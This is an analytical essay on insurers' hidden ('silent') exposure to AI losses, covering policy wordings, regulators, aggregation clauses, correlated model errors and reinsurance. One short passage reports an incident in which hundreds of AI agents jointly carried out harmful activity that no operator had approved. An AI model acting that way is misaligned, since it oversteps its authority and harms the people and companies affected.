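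Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, from June 2026, counters that AI is harder to exclude from a policy than cyber was, that early liability rulings are going against the businesses that use AI rather than its developers, and that falling prices make insurers reluctant to exclude anything.

The first argument depends on whether there is a distinct event to exclude. NotPetya had a date, a point of entry and a list of infected machines. Some AI losses are similar, such as a payment made after a deepfake call, but an engineer's mistake with an AI tool looks much like any other mistake. Cyber was also less clearly defined than it now appears. Insurers managed to write usable exclusions even though Lloyd's definition covered "accidental acts or omissions" as well as attacks, and relied on the phrase "cyber-related" without explaining it.

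A greater difficulty is that AI is often a tool rather than a peril, the insurance term for a cause of loss. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a talk to underwriters and wordings specialists at Lloyd's, listed more frequent and more severe versions of existing claims among the effects of covering AI. A hypothetical professional indemnity insurer might receive 1,000 claims a year, including 30 that begin with a computer attack or failure and 500 others in which somebody used AI for some of the work. Customers might accept a cyber exclusion, which would remove 3% of the claims, but few would pay much for a policy that excluded any use of AI, because that would remove half of them. The insurer could exclude only faulty AI output, but it would then have to establish in each case whether the output or the person who checked it was to blame.

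Computers are also used in nearly all work, so this difference is one of degree. Cyber exclusions work because they mostly apply to computers that fail or are attacked, not to the ordinary work people do on them. An AI exclusion could be similarly narrow and apply only to, say, systems that act without human approval. But it would miss many of the losses Allianz Commercial warns about. If an accountant copies a wrong figure from a chatbot, for example, the exclusion wouldn't apply because the accountant approved the figure.

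AI's role is also harder to prove. Kroll could trace NotPetya to a server in Merck's Ukrainian office, but it was much less certain who had launched the attack, and the parties still disputed this when the trial judge ruled. Finding out whether a criminal used AI is more like finding out who launched NotPetya. Insurers with silent cyber losses could search their files for NotPetya and get a reliable total, which is why PCS could publish one within two years. A similar search would not work for many AI losses.

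Insurance Insider's point about who gets sued suggests another difference between AI and cyber losses. If liability falls on the many businesses that use AI, the losses could be spread over thousands of moderate claims. NotPetya attracted attention because two companies lost so much. A thousand negligence claims of €100,000 would cost €100 million, but no single claim would be large enough to make a board ask questions.

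The argument that falling prices make AI different from cyber is less convincing. Insurers were already complaining about market conditions and broker pressure in 2018, and regulators made them act anyway. The same reluctance would matter more with AI only if no regulator stepped in.

Separate AI policies could take on some of the risk, but they are still small. The largest limits on general sale are US$50 million, a fifth of what Merck collected from its cyber policy, which covered only about an eighth of Merck's total insured loss. The market may grow as cyber insurance did, but an insurer that covered every use of AI would have to understand almost everything its customer does, while a cyber insurer can ask about a company's computer security in a questionnaire. Separate policies seem better suited to defined failures, such as a model that misses an agreed accuracy target, while ordinary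 negligence stays with the insurer that already covers the work.

British and American insurers may be starting to handle AI cover differently. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that certain UK insurers were replacing implied AI cover with express wording in major commercial lines, while US insurers remained focused on exclusions. If that continues, a UK policy could cover an AI mistake that a US policy would exclude.

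### Have supervisors asked about silent AI?

None of the main supervisors appears to have publicly asked insurers in 2025 or 2026 to measure or clarify their silent AI exposure. They may have raised it privately with individual firms, since the PRA gives each firm its own feedback in addition to its general priorities.

Lloyd's has come closest. In May 2026 its chief of performance and strategy, Rachel Turk, said that AI was raising new questions about cover. Wells (2026), in *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*, reports that she acknowledged Lloyd's mixed record of dictating wordings and urged the market to regulate itself. Her immediate concern was cyber insurance, where, seven years after the 2019 order, it is still not always clear whether underwriters mean to cover liability claims. Insurance Times adds that Lloyd's is working with the Lloyd's Market Association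 on clearer cyber wordings.

The PRA set out its 2026 priorities in a letter of 15 January (Truran and Khan, 2026, *Letter from Gareth Truran and Shoib Khan*). According to the consultancy LCP (2026), the PRA warned in the letter that AI can amplify risks, and criticised some London insurers for managing their exposure inadequately. On 23 November, four days after Allianz Commercial's warning, Hughes (2026) reported in *Regulator urges cyber insurers to check broker data flows* that the PRA wanted cyber insurers to examine whether they could get detailed enough exposure data from brokers. Better exposure data would help with AI too, but the request was about cyber insurance. Since 2017, the PRA has also gained a secondary duty to support the industry's competitiveness and growth, which Clifford Chance's *The PRA's 2026 Insurance Supervision Priorities* (2026) describes as an increasing part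 of its focus. This duty may make the PRA slower to impose new requirements.

Supervisors elsewhere have focused on insurers' own defences and use of AI. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on how insurers should govern the AI they use, as ICISA's *Understanding the Implications of Europe's Latest AI Regulatory Guidance* explains. In July 2026 it joined the EU's banking and markets supervisors in warning that advanced AI models "significantly accelerate cyber risks". EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) calls for stronger security and faster responses to incidents.

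In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an association of state regulators, is testing a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems. McGinnis Lochridge's *The Silent Line* describes a pilot in 12 states, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC expanded the pilot in September 2026. Regulators could use the tool to discover that an insurer handles claims with a flawed model, but not to find out how much the insurer might owe because its customers use flawed models.

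The PRA might be able to ask insurers about some hidden AI losses without a new rule. Its 2017 definition of cyber underwriting risk covers losses from accidents as well as attacks, so it probably already includes losses caused by an AI agent deleting a customer's database. Losses from an AI tool's bad advice are probably outside the definition, because the computers worked and the loss is hard to describe as cyber-related. The existing request would therefore leave out most of professional indemnity insurance, where hidden AI losses are most plausible.

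## Could one AI fault produce claims under many policies at once?

Professional indemnity insurers can normally absorb the cost of mistakes because one accountant's error is unrelated to another's. That would change if thousands of accountants used the same AI model and it gave them all the same wrong answer about a tax rule. Insurers call this accumulation, meaning many claims from one event or shared fault. They fear it more than a steady flow of claims, which they can estimate from past records and charge for. Those records may show no accumulation for decades, and then insurers have to pay all the claims at about the same time.

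Allianz Commercial thinks AI is unusually prone to accumulation, in which one fault leads to claims under many policies. In the release on LiveNews.co.nz, it argues that nearly every industry and region is adopting AI at once, and that many systems share the same large language models, training data, cloud infrastructure and data centres. Michael Bruch, its global head of risk consulting advisory services, says in Hinton's article, "An issue with one model could become a worldwide issue." The argument is based on how companies build and buy AI, and the release gives no example of an accumulation that has already happened.

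### Many errors are not always an accumulation

Allianz Commercial also worries about small error rates in AI systems that make many decisions. A system that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes 100 errors a day, or 36,500 a year. Hinton presents this risk together with the risk of shared models, but they are different.

If the errors are independent, most days will bring between 80 and 120 of them, because the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily number varies around its average of 100, is about 10. The errors may be expensive, but an insurer can price the risk after watching for a few months.

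But if a faulty update raises the error rate to one in 100 overnight, the same system makes 10,000 errors a day, and so does every other system of that size that received the update. Nothing in the earlier months would have warned the insurer.

### One claim or a hundred?

A policy's aggregation clause sets out when related claims count as a single claim. If one company's AI makes 100 errors, the clause determines whether they count as one claim or 100, and therefore how many times the deductible and the limit apply.

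In an invented example, a firm's AI tool gives 100 clients the same wrong advice. The firm's professional indemnity policy has a €50,000 deductible and a €2 million limit, both per claim.

| Loss per client | Total loss | Insurer pays if there are 100 claims | Insurer pays if there is one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €4 million | Nothing | €2 million |
| €200,000 | €20 million | €15 million | €2 million |

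The firm wants a single claim when the losses are small, because each would otherwise fall below the deductible, but 100 claims when they are large, because one limit would otherwise have to cover them all. Many policies also cap the total for the year, and a cap of €5 million would reduce the €15 million to €5 million.

A few words in a policy can determine whether many claims count as one, as an English case about pensions shows. The bank Lloyds TSB had to pay more than £100 million to over 20,000 customers whom its salespeople had advised badly, but its insurance had a £1 million deductible for each claim. The policy combined claims that resulted from a "single act or omission" or a related series of them. The bank argued that all the claims resulted from one failure, its poor training of the salespeople. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that each piece of bad advice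 was a separate act, so the bank couldn't combine the claims to get past the deductible.

A company whose chatbot misadvises thousands of customers could easily lose in the same way under that wording, since blaming one faulty model is much the same argument as blaming one failure of training. Other policies combine claims that share an "originating cause", a phrase that English courts read more broadly and that a faulty model would fit fairly well.

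These clauses combine only claims against the same policyholder. If the model misleads clients of 500 different firms, the insurer has at least 500 claims, each with its own limit.

### What correlation does to an insurer's capital

The effect of a shared fault on an insurer's results can be calculated. An insurer has *n* policies, each with the same probability *p* of producing a claim in a year. The correlation *r* measures how far claims on any two policies tend to occur together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The variance of the number of claims, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

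variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The first part, np(1 − p), would be the variance if the policies were independent. The bracket accounts for each policy's correlation with the other n − 1.

With 1,000 policies and a 1% chance of a claim on each, the insurer expects 10 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. If the correlation *r* between claims on any two policies is 0.05, the variance is multiplied by almost 51, to about 504, and the standard deviation rises to about 22. Such a small correlation has this effect because it applies to almost half a million pairs of policies.

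The number of claims can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 22 around an average of 10 means mostly quiet years and a few very bad ones. For example, about eight claims in 99 years out of 100 and about 231 in the other year would produce these figures. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) describes the same split in companies whose staff all defer to one AI model. Their losses stay low in normal quarters and jump in a crisis, so almost no quarter has losses near the average.

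An insurer that started selling these policies ten years ago would probably have seen only quiet years. It would think its customers were slightly safer than they are, and it might cut its prices.

Insurers hold capital to pay for years that are worse than expected. In the European Union, they need enough to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. If each claim costs €1 million, that loss is about €19 million for the independent policies and €231 million for the correlated ones. Expected claims are €10 million in both cases, so the insurer needs €9 million of extra capital for the independent policies and €221 million for the correlated ones. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, the insurer has to charge customers about €10.7 million in the first case and €27.7 million in the second, before its own expenses.

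Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. If claims are independent, selling 10,000 policies instead of 1,000 cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected number of claims to 10%, which is the main reason insurance works. With a correlation of 0.05, it falls only from 225% to 223%.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI claims, and 0.05 is only an illustration. But the calculation shows why an insurer might refuse to cover a risk that has cost it very little so far.

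### How separate records can hide a shared cause

An insurer that reviews each line of business separately may not notice a shared fault even after the claims arrive. For example, five lines might each receive about 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of 10. If a faulty model adds 15 claims to each, every department sees a slightly bad year, but the insurer has 575 claims in total instead of 500. If the lines are otherwise independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about 22, so an excess of 75 is very unlikely to be chance.

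Cyber claims would also arrive long before claims over bad advice, so handlers in the two departments would have little reason to link them.

A claims code for AI would only partly help insurers find a shared fault, because claims labelled "AI" could come from one bad update or from many unrelated mistakes. Insurers would also need to know which model was involved, who supplied it and which version was running.

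### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two companies that use the same model can receive the same wrong answer. Researchers have also tested whether models from different developers go wrong together, and found that they mostly do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistake, as were accurate models from different companies.

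Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them. If they halved the chance of a claim in the earlier example to 0.5% but doubled the correlation to 0.10, expected claims would fall from 10 to five, while the standard deviation would stay at about 22. The insurer would have fewer claims in a normal year but would still need nearly as much capital.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake. But if the models shared a bias against some group, many employers could face discrimination claims over the same applicants.

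AI models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the result (0.78). GPT-4o is now an old model, and the human figure comes from different questions, so the exact size of the gap matters less than its direction.

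*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the bracket from the insurance formula to AI models. Five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and the variance of their votes was 3.1 times what independent votes would have produced. That implies a correlation of about 0.52, since 1 + 4 × 0.52 is roughly 3.1, so the five models were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because the calculation doesn't separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers, and five perfect models would count as one.

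Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to an engineering failure in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then combined several programs by majority vote so that the majority could override one program's mistake. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

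People made correlated errors before AI. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams of human programmers wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs. Accountants who learned from the same textbook can also share a mistake. Insurers have always carried some of this correlated risk, so they need to know how much AI adds to it.

Choosing models that write differently reduces shared errors a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well each pair's answers compressed together. Text that compresses well together shares a lot of structure. Pairs that wrote differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten sets of test questions (an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for capability and meaning).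 Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

None of these correlations can be used directly as *r* in the insurance formula. The researchers gave every model the same questions and counted wrong answers, whereas *r* measures the correlation between insured claims from companies that ask different questions and often catch the mistakes. An error correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a claims correlation of 0.05 or 0.005, though the studies suggest that zero is unlikely.

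They also tested answers to questions rather than actions. In the Hugging Face incident, as Tieman and Markou describe it, hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Many copies of similar systems can evidently misbehave together. But the damage fell mainly on one company, so the many faulty agents did not lead to an accumulation of claims.

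### What Zurich's study adds

The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge* on 23 November 2026, four days after Allianz Commercial's warning. The university warns in its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), that failures could spread across many businesses and entire industries.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the study distinguishes two ways one AI fault could produce claims under many policies. Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic, even if they have different providers and there is no outage.

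The two kinds of failure would probably lead to different insurance claims. A concentration failure is often an outage. People notice it at once, and it mostly leads to cyber and business interruption claims. A correlation failure is more likely to be wrong output from systems that seem to be working. It would lead to professional indemnity, product liability or discrimination claims, perhaps years later.

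The study has much less evidence than its terminology suggests. The university's researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. A joint team then developed the framework. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The study therefore shows that a second large insurer shares Allianz Commercial's worry, but it isn't independent evidence that the worry is justified.

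The framework sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

- limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover
- losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision
- systemic losses whose causes and size hardly anyone could determine in advance

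Allianz Commercial's "grey area" mostly belongs in the third zone, and a faulty update to a popular model in the second. Cueto reports that risks can move between zones as adoption and controls change. The study suggests watching for higher premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. But these signs are ambiguous because insurers may also exclude a risk when they lack data on it.

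Concentration has caused linked outages outside AI. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. The internet company Cloudflare then lost several services for two hours and 28 minutes, because one of them relied on storage that failed along with Google Cloud. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* concludes that a customer who bought from both companies didn't have two independent suppliers. But a cyber policy with an eight-hour waiting period would not have paid for lost income in either outage.

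Cueto says the Zurich study also cites the 2024 outage in which a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. CyberCube estimated soon afterwards that the outage would cost cyber insurers between US$400 million and US$1.5 billion. The top of that range is half of what NotPetya cost insurers, although the outage affected airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. A shared fault can be global and still cost insurers a moderate amount if companies can repair the damage quickly.

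### How insurers model an AI event

The grid of AI events and policy types that Laux and colleagues designed at CyberCube can help an insurer think about accumulation. The row for one family of events, such as failures in the AI supply chain, shows every type of policy that a single event might affect, but not how much the event would cost.

An insurer can estimate the cost of such a fault with the method it uses for hurricanes. It imagines an event, then estimates how many customers the event would reach, what share of them would have an insured loss, and how large each loss would be. It repeats this for many events and gives each a probability.

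In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 20,000 business customers, and 6,000 of them (30%) use the same AI model, either directly or inside other software. If a faulty update causes insured losses at 5% of those 6,000 companies, the insurer receives 300 claims.

| Line of business | Claims | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity | 180 | €200,000 | €36 million |
| Cyber | 90 | €150,000 | €13.5 million |
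| Product liability | 30 | €1 million | €30 million |
| Total | 300 | | €79.5 million |

A manager who looked only at cyber policies would see about a sixth of the loss. The total also depends on guesses, such as how many customers use the model. If 60% did, the loss would be €159 million, but many customers couldn't tell the insurer which model their software supplier uses. The Zurich study recommends that companies map their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, which would help insurers as much as the companies.

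AI modellers have no record comparable to the more than a century of storms that hurricane modellers can check their work against. For the 2024 outage, the top of CyberCube's range of loss estimates was almost four times the bottom, even though the outage had already happened and its cause was known. The range for an AI event that hasn't happened should be much wider.

### What reinsurers might do in 2027

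How much an insurer loses in an accumulation depends partly on its reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Under a common type of reinsurance contract, the reinsurer pays when the total from one event exceeds an agreed amount. Suppose a contract covers all three lines in the table and pays up to €50 million above the first €10 million of each event. If the 300 claims count as one event, the reinsurer pays €50 million and the insurer bears the remaining €29.5 million. If they count as 300 separate events, none reaches €10 million, and the insurer bears the full €79.5 million.

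The definition of an event therefore matters even more here than in the professional indemnity policy. A hurricane is easy to identify as a single event, and reinsurance contracts often treat the damage it causes within a fixed number of hours as one loss. That kind of definition doesn't fit a model that gives subtly wrong advice for eight months.

Many reinsurance contracts start on 1 January, so insurers are now negotiating the terms for 2027. No major reinsurer appears to have said publicly how it will treat AI in those contracts. Reinsurers could leave AI unmentioned, limit what they pay for AI events, or exclude those events. With an exclusion, the insurer in the example would have to pay the full €79.5 million itself, because its own policies would still cover its customers.

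That mismatch would pressure insurers to exclude AI too, or at least charge for it. But according to Cueto, Reuters found in August 2026 that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber wordings apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Insurers that do this keep the risk, so they have a strong reason to check that their reinsurance covers it too.

The Zurich study raises the possibility of schemes that combine public and private money to cover the largest losses, and mentions those for natural catastrophes and terrorism as general examples. Governments usually set up such schemes after a disaster has driven private insurers away. Designing one for AI would be hard before anyone can say what an AI disaster would look like.

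### What keeps losses from piling up

Companies use the same model for very different work, which limits how many of them one mistake can harm. A model that gets a rule on Portuguese farm subsidies wrong may cause problems for a few dozen accountants but not for a retailer or a hospital using the same model. An outage, however, stops every use at once.

Developers can release updates in stages. If a faulty update goes to 1% of customers first and the developer spots the fault within a day, the other 99% never receive it. The Google Cloud update did so much damage partly because it wasn't released this way. Some companies also keep an older version of a model until they have tested the new one. This protects them well against sudden faults, but much less against an unnoticed weakness that was in the training data from the start.

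Human checks reduce the number of errors that turn into losses. If reviewers had caught 90% of the errors behind the 231 claims in the earlier bad year, the insurer would have received about 23 claims. But a plausible mistake can get past almost all reviewers. Business Quarter points out that AI agents increasingly start transactions or change business records without a person approving each step, so reviewers will see fewer of the errors.

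A company can also switch to another provider or keep working without the faulty part. Netflix stayed available during a major outage at Amazon's cloud business because its engineers had designed the service to tolerate failures, according to Info-Tech Research Group. The large retailer in Allianz Commercial's files had no such fallback and went back to paper. But switching mainly helps with outages. A company has no reason to switch if it doesn't know its model is wrong, and the replacement may well make some of the same mistakes.

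Policy limits cap what an insurer can lose on each policy, but not how many policies a fault can affect. An insurer with 1,000 policies of €10 million each could in theory lose €10 billion to a single fault. It could set a lower combined limit for all losses connected to one AI provider, as some insurers have done with other shared risks. To do that sensibly, it would first have to find out which customers depend on that provider.
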